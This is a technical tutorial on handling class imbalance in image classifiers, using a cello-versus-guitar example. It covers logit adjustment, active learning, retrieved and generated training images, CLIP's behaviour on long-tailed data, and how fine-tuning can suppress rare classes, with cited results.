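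Adjusting the retrained network's outputs for the original class frequencies corrects much of this, but it also changes the label back to "guitar". If the retrained network ranks the photographs no better than the original did, retraining has achieved nothing that a lower threshold for "cello" couldn't. Buda and colleagues found that retraining improved ranking on images, but Andersen and colleagues found no consistent gain on clinical data, so developers need to check the AUC, which measures ranking, on their own photographs.

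The benchmarks also favour rebalancing, because nearly all of them use test sets with equal numbers of images from each class. In a collection with ten guitars for every cello, a correction that improves accuracy on such a test can add more mistakes than it removes.

### Choosing a method

Wrong labels come first, because oversampling and class weights multiply the influence of any guitar in the cello folder.

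If a threshold sweep finds a setting with good recall for both instruments, developers don't need to retrain. Those who have to train a new network anyway can use the logit-adjusted loss with a strength of 1. It needs no extra images and almost no extra computing time, and more complicated methods add little at an imbalance of ten to one. If the probabilities themselves matter, ordinary training with a separate threshold is safer.

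If no threshold works well and cello recall is still rising when training stops, longer training or balanced batches may be enough. If recall is no longer rising, the next test could be refitting the last layer on balanced batches, which takes little compute. A clear rise in AUC on new photographs would mean that the features were already good and the last layer was weighting them badly.

If the AUC stays low after that but climbs steeply with more cellos in the training set, the network lacks information about cellos. No weight or margin can supply that information, so it is better to collect new photographs or improve the features.

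## Adding cello images and changing the labels

If the 100 cello photographs leave out some kinds of picture entirely, only new photographs can help. Suppose all 100 were taken at ten orchestral concerts and show the cellists from the front. The set then has no cellos seen from behind, none in a child's hands and none in a living room. Cropping or mirroring the existing photographs can't add these pictures.

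### How little a near-duplicate adds

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derived the "effective number" behind their loss weights from a simple picture of repetition. Suppose a class has N distinct kinds of image, and each new photograph either repeats a kind already in the set or adds a new one. If the set covers E kinds so far, the next photograph is new with probability 1 − E/N. Adding up these probabilities over n photographs gives

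effective number = (1 − b^n) / (1 − b), where b = (N − 1)/N

The first photograph counts as 1, the second as b, the third as b², and so on. The result depends heavily on N:

| Kinds of image, N | b | 100 photographs count as | 1,000 photographs count as | The 101st photograph adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 0.90 |

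If photographs from the same concert are more or less interchangeable, the cello set belongs in the first row because its pictures come from ten concerts. Another 900 pictures from those concerts would add almost nothing, while one picture from a new setting would add a kind of image the set lacks.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real photographs overlap partially and nobody can count N directly. Cui and colleagues tried four values of b, used the same one for every class, and kept whichever gave the lowest error. The best value was always 0.9999 on CIFAR-10, but between 0.9 and 0.999 on CIFAR-100. They suggest that narrower classes have fewer distinct kinds of image. For the cello set, counting players, rooms and camera angles is more informative than counting files.

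### Collecting real photographs

If the classifier mostly misses cellos without a bow, developers using targeted collection look for more pictures of those. About 30 of the 100 cello photographs show no bow, so 900 more chosen at random would include about 270 such pictures. By searching for them directly, developers could get the same number by collecting 270 photographs instead of 900.

In *Beyond Objects*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on either 5 or 10 real photographs per class, for aircraft models, cars, birds and pets. With 10 images instead of 5, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.2%. The average for CLIP, a network trained on web images and captions, rose from 71.0% to 77.2%, though its accuracy on pets, already 92.8%, rose by less than a percentage point. The extra images weren't chosen to correct a known weakness, so images chosen that way might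 help more. Going from 100 cello images to 200 would probably help less than going from 5 to 10.

### Letting the classifier choose what to label

Unlabelled photographs are often plentiful, but having people label them is expensive. If one photograph in eleven shows a cello, finding 900 cellos by going through the photographs in random order means labelling about 9,900 of them. In active learning, the current classifier scores the unlabelled photographs, people label a small selection based on those scores, and the classifier is trained again.

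The usual rule for choosing images to label is to select those the classifier is least sure of. When a class is rare, most of these images belong to other classes. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) proposes starting with images whose probability of belonging to the rare class is just above 50%, then moving to those with higher probabilities. Suppose five photographs have cello probabilities of 95%, 70%, 52%, 48% and 5%, and there is time to label two. The usual rule selects those at 52% and 48%, a search for likely cellos selects those at 95% and 70%, and the new rule selects those at 52% and 70%.

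They tested these rules by searching for one class at a time in long-tailed collections, starting from one example of the class and five of other things. Each of 25 rounds added ten labels. To measure variety, they divided each class into 32 groups of similar images and counted the groups in which the search had found at least one. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, where a class had 1% of the images on average, the results were:

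| Selection rule | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Random | 11% |
| Least certain | 90% |
| Most likely positive | 88% |
| Positive first, least certain | 95% |

Random selection found only 3.6% of the class's images, while the least-certain rule found 61%. The new rule's lead over the least-certain rule was much smaller on plant photographs, at 68.4% to 67.8%. On the other two collections, more than 80% of the images the new rule selected belonged to the class. At that rate, finding 900 cellos would require labeling about 1,100 images.

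A ranking by cello probability reflects the classifier's bias towards "guitar". The doubtful photographs of upright brown bodies have a cello probability of 33%, so they would rank below every photograph above 50%. Correcting for the prior first raises them to 83% and moves them up the list. An electric cello that the classifier confidently calls a guitar would still be near the bottom, so it is worth labelling some random photographs too.

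Active learning doesn't always save this much. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing which images to label, using ordinary classifiers with 10% of the images labelled. On a long-tailed CIFAR-10, random selection gave a balanced accuracy of 28.8%, and choosing the images the classifier was least confident about gave 30.6%. On images of tissue samples, the same change raised balanced accuracy from 46.9% to 56.5%. Their own method also uses a large pretrained model and reached 40.9% on CIFAR-10, but the pretrained model alone scored 43.1%, so little of that accuracy can be attributed to how the images were selected.

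Studies also disagree about core-set selection, which picks images that together represent the whole collection. In the search by Zaher and colleagues, it did slightly worse than random selection because a representative sample contains few images of a rare class. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) found it competitive with random selection and typically better, even at high imbalance. However, they trained networks to mark regions within images, which is a different task from searching for one class with 250 labels.

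The test photographs need to come from a random sample, whichever rule selects the training photographs. Each round of selection changes the class counts, so any logit adjustment has to use the new counts.

### Retrieving photographs from the web

Large web collections already contain many cello pictures with captions. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues compared retrieving such pictures with generating new ones in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024). They searched LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, either for captions containing a class name or for images and captions similar to a description of the class. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on the same collection. From both the retrieved and the generated images, they kept the 30% in each class that best matched the class name.

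They then trained CLIP further on either the generated or the retrieved images and fitted a new last layer to each benchmark's own training images. On aircraft models, accuracy was 64.9% without extra images, 68.7% with 139,000 generated ones and 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved ones. It took about 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. Across five benchmarks, retrieved images always did at least as well as the same number of generated ones.

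*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that images retrieved from LAION-400M, a smaller collection, were themselves unbalanced, sometimes mislabelled, and different from the task's images. A search for "cello" might also return cello cases, album covers and portraits of cellists without their instruments. When a caption contained two class names, Geng and colleagues kept a copy of the image under each label, so a photograph captioned "cello and guitar duo" would be in both folders. They also removed retrieved copies of test images, which is essential because popular photographs appear on many websites.

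### Generated cellos

Generated images can greatly improve recall on rare classes. Yang and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to the real training images in a long-tailed bird dataset, then added generated images until each species had about 200 images, including repeated copies of the real ones. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 53.5% on species with fewer than five real images, and from 86.0% to 88.4% on the common species.

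Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *ChimeraLoRA*, tested a more extreme case. Half of the classes had up to 500 real images, and the other half had 4 real images, to which they added 500 generated ones:

| Dataset | Rare classes, real only | Rare classes, with generated | Common classes, real only | Common classes, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.1% | 81.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
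| ImageNet, 100 classes | 79.1% | 91.6% | 78.8% | 88.8% |
| Textures (DTD) | 46.7% | 56.6% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
| Satellite images | 13.6% | 51.3% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Flowers | 94.2% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The average gain on rare classes was 14.7 points, but without the satellite images it would have been 9.

In both experiments, the new images added views of the rare classes but also evened out the class sizes. Evening out the sizes changes the prior, which raises recall on rare classes even if the network learns nothing else from the images. The texture results suggest that the gain came from the changed prior. When every texture class had only 4 real images, there was no imbalance to remove, and adding 500 generated images per class lowered accuracy. In the long-tailed test, the generated images raised accuracy on rare classes and lowered it on common ones, much as moving a decision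 threshold would.

But generated images can also add useful information. In the balanced tests by Yang and colleagues, CLIP averaged 78.5% accuracy with 5 real and 100 generated images per class, slightly better than with 10 real images alone. Generating from 10 real images raised accuracy to 83.6%, so real photographs were still worth collecting. As with any retraining, a fair test compares the result with the original network after logit adjustment.

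Generators also get details wrong. Geng and colleagues found generated airliners with the wrong number of engines and a "flute" that barely looked like one. A generated cello might similarly have six strings, a round sound hole or no endpin, making it look more like a guitar. Training on such pictures as "cello" could make the classifier worse at telling the two apart. Kim and colleagues found that generators adapted to randomly cropped photographs tended to cut objects off, so the team made sure that each crop contained the whole object.

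Low variety is harder to notice, because each picture can look fine on its own. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that a standard image generator trained on long-tailed data mostly produced near-copies of the training images for its rare classes. A generator trained from scratch on the 1,100 instrument photographs could likewise produce near-copies of the cello photographs. These extra files would not raise the effective number, because they would add no new kinds of image.

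Newer generators haven't solved this problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, images from newer generators tended to produce worse classifiers, even though they looked better and followed prompts more closely. In a related test on locating objects, average precision was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 with images from a 2022 generator and 3.1 with images from an August 2025 generator.

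They traced the decline partly to limited variety in the generated images. Density measures how closely generated images cluster around real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with a generated one nearby. Many of the weaker generators had high density and low coverage. Detailed captions of real photographs improved variety and overall shapes but did little for fine texture. They never trained a classifier on real and generated images together, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from adding some generated cellos to 100 real ones.

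### When the new images bring a shortcut

Added photographs can teach the network something false about the rare class. Suppose 30% of the original photographs of each instrument show a concert stage, and developers add 900 cellos, all on stages:

| Training photographs | Cellos before | Cellos after | Guitars |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a stage | 30 | 930 | 300 |
| Elsewhere | 70 | 70 | 700 |

The training set now has equal numbers of cello and guitar images overall. Away from the stage, there are still ten guitars for every cello, so the classifier is as likely as before to label a hard-to-identify cello in a living room "guitar". On a stage, there are now about three cellos for every guitar, so the classifier labels some hard-to-identify guitars "cello".

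Yang and colleagues measured a similar effect with generated aircraft. They described the background and pose of each real image in words and used those descriptions to prompt the generator. The classifier's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 73.8% when the prompts for each aircraft model used backgrounds and poses from the photographs of all the models, rather than only from its own few photographs. Part of the gain came from variety alone, since using 100 backgrounds and poses invented by a language model gave 72.1%.

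Before training, developers can make a table like the one above, with a row for each common setting. After training, they can measure recall separately for cellos on stages, cellos elsewhere, guitars on stages and guitars elsewhere. If overall cello recall rises but recall for cellos elsewhere doesn't, the new images have mainly taught the network about stages. Developers can also cover the instruments and train a second network on what is left. If that network still predicts the labels well on new photographs with the instruments covered, the photographs contain other clues to the label.

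Generated images may carry a less visible clue in the generator's texture. If only the cellos are generated, the network could learn to associate that texture with "cello". Generating some guitars with the same prompts and backgrounds removes that association, and a few generated guitars kept out of training can test for it. If the classifier often calls them cellos but usually labels real guitars correctly, it has probably learned the texture.

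### Several labels for one photograph

Some errors come from the label list, and more photographs won't fix them. A picture of a cellist beside a guitarist has two right answers, but softmax makes them compete. With logits of 3.0 for cello and 3.5 for guitar, it gives 38% and 62%. The alternative is to treat each label as its own yes-or-no question, using the sigmoid function:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

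The same logits then give 95% for cello and 97% for guitar, and the classifier can return both.

Pictures often show several kinds of object. Giunchiglia and colleagues found this in 236 of the 504 ImageNet pictures labelled "guitar", and in 166 of the 188 labelled "koto", a Japanese zither. The people who label the pictures therefore have to record whether each instrument is present. If they mark only the cello in a picture of a cello and a guitar, training wrongly treats the guitar as absent.

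Asking about each instrument separately doesn't remove the imbalance, because the question "is there a cello?" still has ten times as many "no" examples as "yes" examples. Cui and colleagues found an error rate of 29.6% with either function when they tested on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Separate questions also don't help with an ambiguous picture of a single instrument, since only one of the two labels is right.

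### Answering "string instrument"

When the classifier is unsure about a picture, it can give a less specific answer. In a hierarchy of labels, "string instrument" is the parent of "cello", "guitar" and "violin", and its probability is the sum of theirs. It is therefore at least as probable as any of them, so choosing the most probable label would never favour a specific answer. Developers have to decide how much to value a correct but vague answer compared with a correct, specific one.

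Suppose a correct specific answer earns 1 point, a correct general answer 0.5, and a wrong answer −1. A photograph of an upright brown body has a probability of 64% for guitar, 32% for cello and 4% for something that isn't a string instrument. The expected scores are:

- "guitar": 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28
- "cello": 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36
- "string instrument": 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.44

The general answer is the best of the three, but only because wrong answers are penalized. Without that penalty, "guitar" would be best, by 0.64 to 0.48.

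Developers should adjust the probabilities to the class frequencies in the collection before applying the rule, because these frequencies can change which answer scores highest. In a collection with equal numbers of cellos and guitars, the same evidence would give about 80% for cello and 16% for guitar, if the other 4% stayed the same. "Cello" would then score 0.60, higher than the general answer.

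People also fall back on general labels for instruments they don't know. Giunchiglia and colleagues had two groups of eight people sort the same 450 pictures, 50 of which ImageNet labels "koto". One group chose from instrument names. The three members who never used "koto" each used "stringed instrument" between 144 and 162 times, more than anyone else in the group. The other group sorted by visible features, and all eight used "13 strings" at least 16 times. Their answers weren't necessarily right, but asking about a bow, an endpin or f-holes may get more information from people who can't tell a cello from a double bass.

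Training can also use general labels. If nobody can tell which instrument a photograph shows, the label "string instrument" is more accurate than a guess of "guitar". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability the network gives to all string instruments, so this loss doesn't push the network towards any one of them.

A general answer can also hide the original problem. In the two-curve model with d = 2 and ten guitars per cello, every photograph shows a string instrument, so the scoring rule above gives a specific label only when its probability is over 75%. It labels 95% of the guitars "guitar". Of the cellos, it labels 24% "cello", 41% "string instrument" and 35% "guitar". The ordinary rule labels 44% of the cellos "cello" and 56% "guitar", so the scoring rule gives cellos fewer wrong labels but also fewer "cello" labels. Developers who count every "string instrument" as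 correct would report 65% accuracy for cellos and miss that the classifier labels only 24% of them "cello".

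## Models pretrained on web images and captions

Developers with only 100 cello photographs can start from a network already trained on many more. CLIP, for instance, learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions, and it can label a photograph without any training on the developers' own pictures. But guitars probably outnumber cellos on the web too, so CLIP could also have learned to mistake cellos for guitars.

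### Labelling an image by comparing it with text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its list with those for "a photo of a guitar" and "a photo of a cello". Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, write the rule as

label = the class k with the largest cos(image, text for k)

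where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. If the cosine is 0.27 for cello and 0.24 for guitar, the answer is "cello". Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples of either instrument. The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so a common class can't gain an advantage from a longer one.

Training CLIP doesn't require a list of classes either. The model scores each image in a batch against every caption in the batch, and softmax turns each image's scores into probabilities. The loss is low when each image's own caption gets a high probability. Training also uses a second loss, which compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

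In principle, this removes much of the bias towards common labels. Suppose a batch contains 1,100 instrument photographs, 1,000 with the caption "a guitar" and 100 with the caption "a cello", and a third of the photographs showing an upright brown body are of cellos. For those photographs, the loss is lowest when the 100 cello captions have a total probability of 1/3 and the 1,000 guitar captions have a total of 2/3. Each cello caption then gets 1/300, five times the 1/1,500 that each guitar caption gets.

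A single cello caption is therefore five times as probable as a single guitar caption. When the classifier compares the photograph with one caption per instrument, it assigns "cello" a probability of 83%. The repeated guitar captions have the same effect as the logarithms in a logit-adjusted loss. In practice the correction is only partial, because real captions vary and real networks don't reach the exact minimum, and it doesn't make up for the scarcity of cello examples.

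### Counting concepts in captions

Web collections have no class labels, so researchers use the captions to estimate how many images show a cello. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms, so that "cellos" counts as "cello", and searched for 4,029 concepts. They also used a separate network to detect the same concepts in the images, and counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both.

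Images and their captions often disagreed, and the share of pairs with no concept in common ranged from 5% in LAION-400M to 36% in YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. Synonyms are another difficulty, because a search for "cello" misses "violoncello". *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a count that uses a language model to include synonyms. Ambiguous words produce false matches, because a search for "bass" finds instruments, singers and fish.

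### Accuracy and frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets, including ImageNet. Average accuracy followed a roughly log-linear pattern:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pairs with the concept)

Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If b were 10 points (an invented figure), cellos would be 10 points behind guitars in a collection with a million guitar pictures and 100,000 cello pictures. Closing the gap would take another 900,000 cello pictures, and gaining 10 more points after that would take nine million more.

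More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. Concepts that were rare in one collection also tended to be rare in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so combining collections may not make them much less rare.

Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!*, a test set of 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower on this set than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. CLIP's overall accuracy on ImageNet is between 60% and 80%, but *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* reports accuracy below 10% for more than ten ImageNet concepts, including the night snake.

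### Rare, difficult or badly captioned

These correlations can't show that rarity causes the errors, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. *Let It Wag!* includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which non-experts could easily mistake for other snakes and birds. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also points out that ImageNet's classes differ in difficulty and that some overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". More data can't remove errors caused by overlapping classes.

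Captions could be part of the cause too. A network can't learn the word "cello" from a photograph of a young cellist captioned "our daughter's first recital". Counting only pairs where the concept appears in both image and caption excludes such examples, but the network that tags the images may also be worse at recognizing rare concepts. It would then undercount the concepts that CLIP recognizes poorly.

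Udandarao and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that models do well on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They took a collection of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and retrained on the rest. Accuracy fell overall, but the log-linear pattern remained. However, the published trend lines average over groups of concepts, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on any single concept.

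Few tests cover musical instruments, and there seems to be no published comparison of CLIP's errors on cellos and guitars. Stable Diffusion models failed to draw the ocarina, a small wind instrument that Udandarao and colleagues class as a rare concept, but a failure to generate images of an instrument is weak evidence about how well models recognise it.

### Raising rare concepts during pretraining

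Changing the frequencies and retraining gives better evidence of cause. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, did this with a method called DynamiCS. It uses an existing image network to sort the collection into about 50,000 clusters of similar pictures. In each pass through the data, the number of pictures it draws from cluster i is

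S_i = T × c_i^α / (sum of c_j^α over all clusters)

where c_i is the size of the cluster and T is the total number of pictures to draw. An α of 1 keeps the original proportions, and an α of 0 takes the same number from every cluster. Liang and colleagues used 0.2. With one cluster of 1,000 guitars, one of 100 cellos and a total of 550, that gives 337 guitars and 213 cellos, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.6. Each cello appears about twice per pass, and the selection of guitars changes from pass to pass.

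They compared four ways of drawing half of a collection of 130 million pairs. Every network trained on the same total number of pictures:

| How the half is drawn | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| At random, once | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| At random, again for each pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| By cluster, once | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| By cluster, again for each pass (DynamiCS) | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Sampling by cluster raised accuracy on the rare concepts by 8 to 10 points. All four networks were tested on the same images, so the difficulty of the concepts can't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from training on more varied images rather than from seeing rare concepts more often, because large clusters contain many near-duplicates and the method draws fewer of them.

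Compared with a fixed random half of the data, DynamiCS raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered it on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%. Cars may belong to the large clusters that the method samples less.

### Models that answer in words

Some newer models, such as the open model LLaVA 1.5 (2023), join an image network to a language model and answer questions in sentences. In *From Head to Tail* (2025), Song, Qu and colleagues analysed the conversations about images that LLaVA 1.5's developers used in the last stage of its training. The rarest 98% of object types accounted for only 10% of the examples.

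Song and colleagues then examined LLaVA's wrong answers on two benchmarks, POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, and MME, a broader test. The wrong answers tended to involve rarer entities (nouns, objects and pairs of objects) than the correct ones. Song and colleagues also concluded that rare entities cause most of the failures, but this is less informative because "rare" here includes almost everything. The half of the failures with the rarest entities covered more than 99% of all entities, and those entities accounted for about 69% of the training examples.

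They also removed training examples dominated by common entities and generated new ones for rare entities. This raised LLaVA's average score on 11 benchmarks by 4.36% without enlarging the training set. The increase is relative, so a score of 60 would become about 62.6.

Emotion recognition is one case of one-sided confusion. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos of 11 emotions, with 45 videos of each. The models' training data is private, so they estimated how common each emotion was from the frequency of its word in Google's collection of scanned books. Across the 11 emotions, the correlation between word frequency and F1 score was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 for happiness and 0.09 for helplessness.

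The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues argue that similarity between the two emotions alone would cause errors in both directions, so the models must be defaulting to common labels. But "sadness" is also the broader word, and calling a disappointed person sad is only partly wrong. A network trained on balanced data could make the same one-sided errors, much as a person might call a cello a string instrument.

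Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos with equal numbers of each emotion. Its answers became more evenly spread across emotions, and it recognised rare ones better. Balanced training can therefore reduce errors on rare emotions, but this result doesn't show what caused those errors in pretraining. Agarwal and colleagues call word frequency a non-causal proxy.

### Why CLIP is less biased than ordinary training

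Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CLIP models on ImageNet classes depended less on class frequency than the accuracy of ordinary supervised classifiers did. The number of images CLIP assigned to each class hardly depended on frequency. A model that labelled uncertain images "guitar" would use that label too often, so the bias toward common labels seems much weaker in CLIP. This is compatible with the log-linear pattern, because a network can recognise rare things poorly without systematically giving them common labels.

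To find the reason, they trained CLIP and an ordinary classifier from scratch with the same image network, a ResNet-50, on about 450,000 ImageNet pictures for which the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags were available. CLIP was more accurate and less biased with fuller captions. When they replaced the captions with a fixed phrase containing only the class name, CLIP lost much of this advantage. Its predictions were still less biased than the ordinary classifier's, so something other than the language had to be responsible for the rest.

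Wen and colleagues think CLIP is more robust to unbalanced data because the set of classes changes from batch to batch. A batch of 1,024 pictures contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so CLIP never compared an image with all of them at once. To imitate this, they had the ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of the classes at each training step. This made it about as robust as CLIP with the fixed phrases, and subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

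Their intuition is that when the network trains on a rare class, most of the common classes are absent, so they interfere less with the rare one. The technique can't help a classifier with only two labels, because leaving out either "guitar" or "cello" leaves only one label.

Other experiments showed that training on web data alone doesn't make a network robust. When the number of images was held constant, the extreme imbalance of web data made CLIP more biased. Using more varied images or more data reduced the bias.

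CLIP's robustness also has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut the rare classes to one picture each, a CLIP model trained from scratch on this small set failed on them too. Using the unchanged text network from a fully pretrained CLIP largely solved the problem. An ordinary classifier came close to this result only when it used both CLIP's text vectors and random subsets of the classes.

Models pretrained on at least 400 million image-caption pairs mostly confused a few closely related classes with one another. Models trained on 12 to 15 million pairs had trouble separating the classes they recognized least accurately from most other classes. If a model trained on the larger datasets mislabels a cello, it is therefore more likely to call it another string instrument than a piano.

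### Fine-tuning can bring the error back

Developers often train a pretrained model further on their own photographs, which is called fine-tuning. If those photographs are unbalanced, the model can lose much of its advantage on rare classes. Shi and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-LT, using a logit-adjusted loss whenever they trained:

| What changes in CLIP | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
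|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| A new last layer | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| All weights | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| A few added weights (LIFT) | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Without fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classified 67.7% of the tail images, compared with 8.8% for the ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues trained on ImageNet-LT alone. But the tail classes are rare in ImageNet-LT only because its creators removed most of their pictures, and CLIP may have learned from many pictures of them on the web.

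Fine-tuning all the weights lowered accuracy on rare classes by 14 points. This drop didn't show in overall accuracy, which was the same as with a new last layer. Shi and colleagues found that the fine-tuning changed the distances between the features of a rare class's training images, but the features of new images of that class didn't follow the same pattern. Logit adjustment relies on each class looking the same in training and in use, so it could no longer fully correct the bias.

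The paper's remedy, LIFT, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains about 0.6 million new ones, less than 1% as many as CLIP's image network has. It also starts the last layer from CLIP's text vectors instead of random numbers, which raised tail accuracy from 63.2% to 73.4%. In another test, updating a small, arbitrary selection of CLIP's own weights reached 72.2%, so how many weights change seems to matter more than which ones.

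Light fine-tuning still needs a correction for the class prior. In a simpler version of LIFT with a random starting point, ordinary cross-entropy gave 84.7% accuracy on head classes but only 33.7% on tail classes. The logit-adjusted loss lowered head accuracy to 79.7% and raised tail accuracy to 61.7%.

### Confusion with related classes

Even light fine-tuning causes some new errors. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CUE*, fine-tuned CLIP with LIFT on a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. The fine-tuned model mislabelled many pictures that CLIP had labelled correctly, especially in the rare classes, and most of the wrong labels were of related classes. They call this concept confusion and attribute it to giving each picture only one label. If every guitar photograph trains the network to treat "cello" as completely wrong, the network may lose features that the two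 instruments share, and the common class then dominates the features that remain.

CUE gives each training picture two sets of extra labels. The first is the five wrong classes that the original CLIP scores highest for that picture, and the second is a language model's list of related classes. Additional yes-or-no losses train the network to recognise all of these, while the main loss still trains it to predict the one correct label.

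| Dataset | Rare, LIFT | Rare, CUE | All, LIFT | All, CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 74.3% | 82.0% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-LT | 71.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Places-LT | 50.5% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

Adding a label to a picture helps more when it is related to the true one, as "guitar" is to "cello". On CIFAR-100, using only the labels from CLIP gave 81.6% on the rare classes, while five random labels gave 75.0% and the five that CLIP scored lowest gave 72.5%. These results are stronger evidence for the remedy than for the explanation behind it, since related labels could help for other reasons. On the two larger datasets, the overall gain was less than half a point. The method also needs a long list of classes. With only guitars and cellos, every picture would get both labels, so the extra losses would not help the model tell them apart.

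### When look-alikes compete

The experiments closest to the cello case are in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 20 classes from each of six datasets, including ones of foods, birds and aircraft. Most of the classes formed look-alike pairs, with many training pictures of one and very few of the other. The researchers then fine-tuned models that answer by writing a class name.

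During fine-tuning on the more specialised datasets, accuracy on the common classes approached 100% within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the rare classes fell below its starting level and stayed there. On the food dataset, average recall over all 20 classes fell from 86.4% to 81.9%, so the model performed better without fine-tuning.

Recall on the rare classes fell as the imbalance ratio grew. For birds and aircraft, it had collapsed once the ratio reached about 30 to 1, while for foods most of it remained beyond 100 to 1. At a fixed ratio, recall fell almost steadily as the rare classes looked more like the common ones. The two-curve model predicts both effects.

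The models received a written prompt with each picture, and some prompts described every class. Ben Baruch and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with one such description recognised more of the rare classes when they tested it with a different one. These are the recalls for the rare classes:

| Dataset | Same prompt | Other prompts, average | Best other prompt | Same prompt, rare classes oversampled |
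|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foods | 65.7% | 71.7% | 75.7% | 69.9% |
| Birds | 40.8% | 46.3% | 59.5% | 57.4% |
| Aircraft | 35.5% | 41.0% | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| Dogs | 57.0% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 60.0% |

The average is the fairer guide, because developers can't know in advance which prompt will work best. Changing the prompt also lowered recall on the common classes, by 0.2 points for foods and 6.6 for birds. Averaging the scores from several prompts roughly halved this loss overall. Combining a new prompt with oversampling helped further, and the best combination reached 71.0% on the rare birds. Rewording a prompt that only listed the class names brought no such gain.

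A further test suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the models' ability to recognise the rare classes without erasing it. Ben Baruch and colleagues separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining in the language part of the model, then gradually reduced the fine-tuning effect to zero. With the prompt unchanged, recall rose from 67.9% to 89.2% on the rare foods and from 34.3% to 77.7% on the rare aircraft. A new prompt recovers only part of this gain, apparently because it only slightly reduces the model's reliance on what it learned in fine-tuning.

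These experiments used far more extreme ratios than ten to one, with as few as one to five pictures of each rare class. At low ratios, recall on the rare classes stayed high and changing the prompt made little difference, so fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of guitars and 100 of cellos would probably do less damage.
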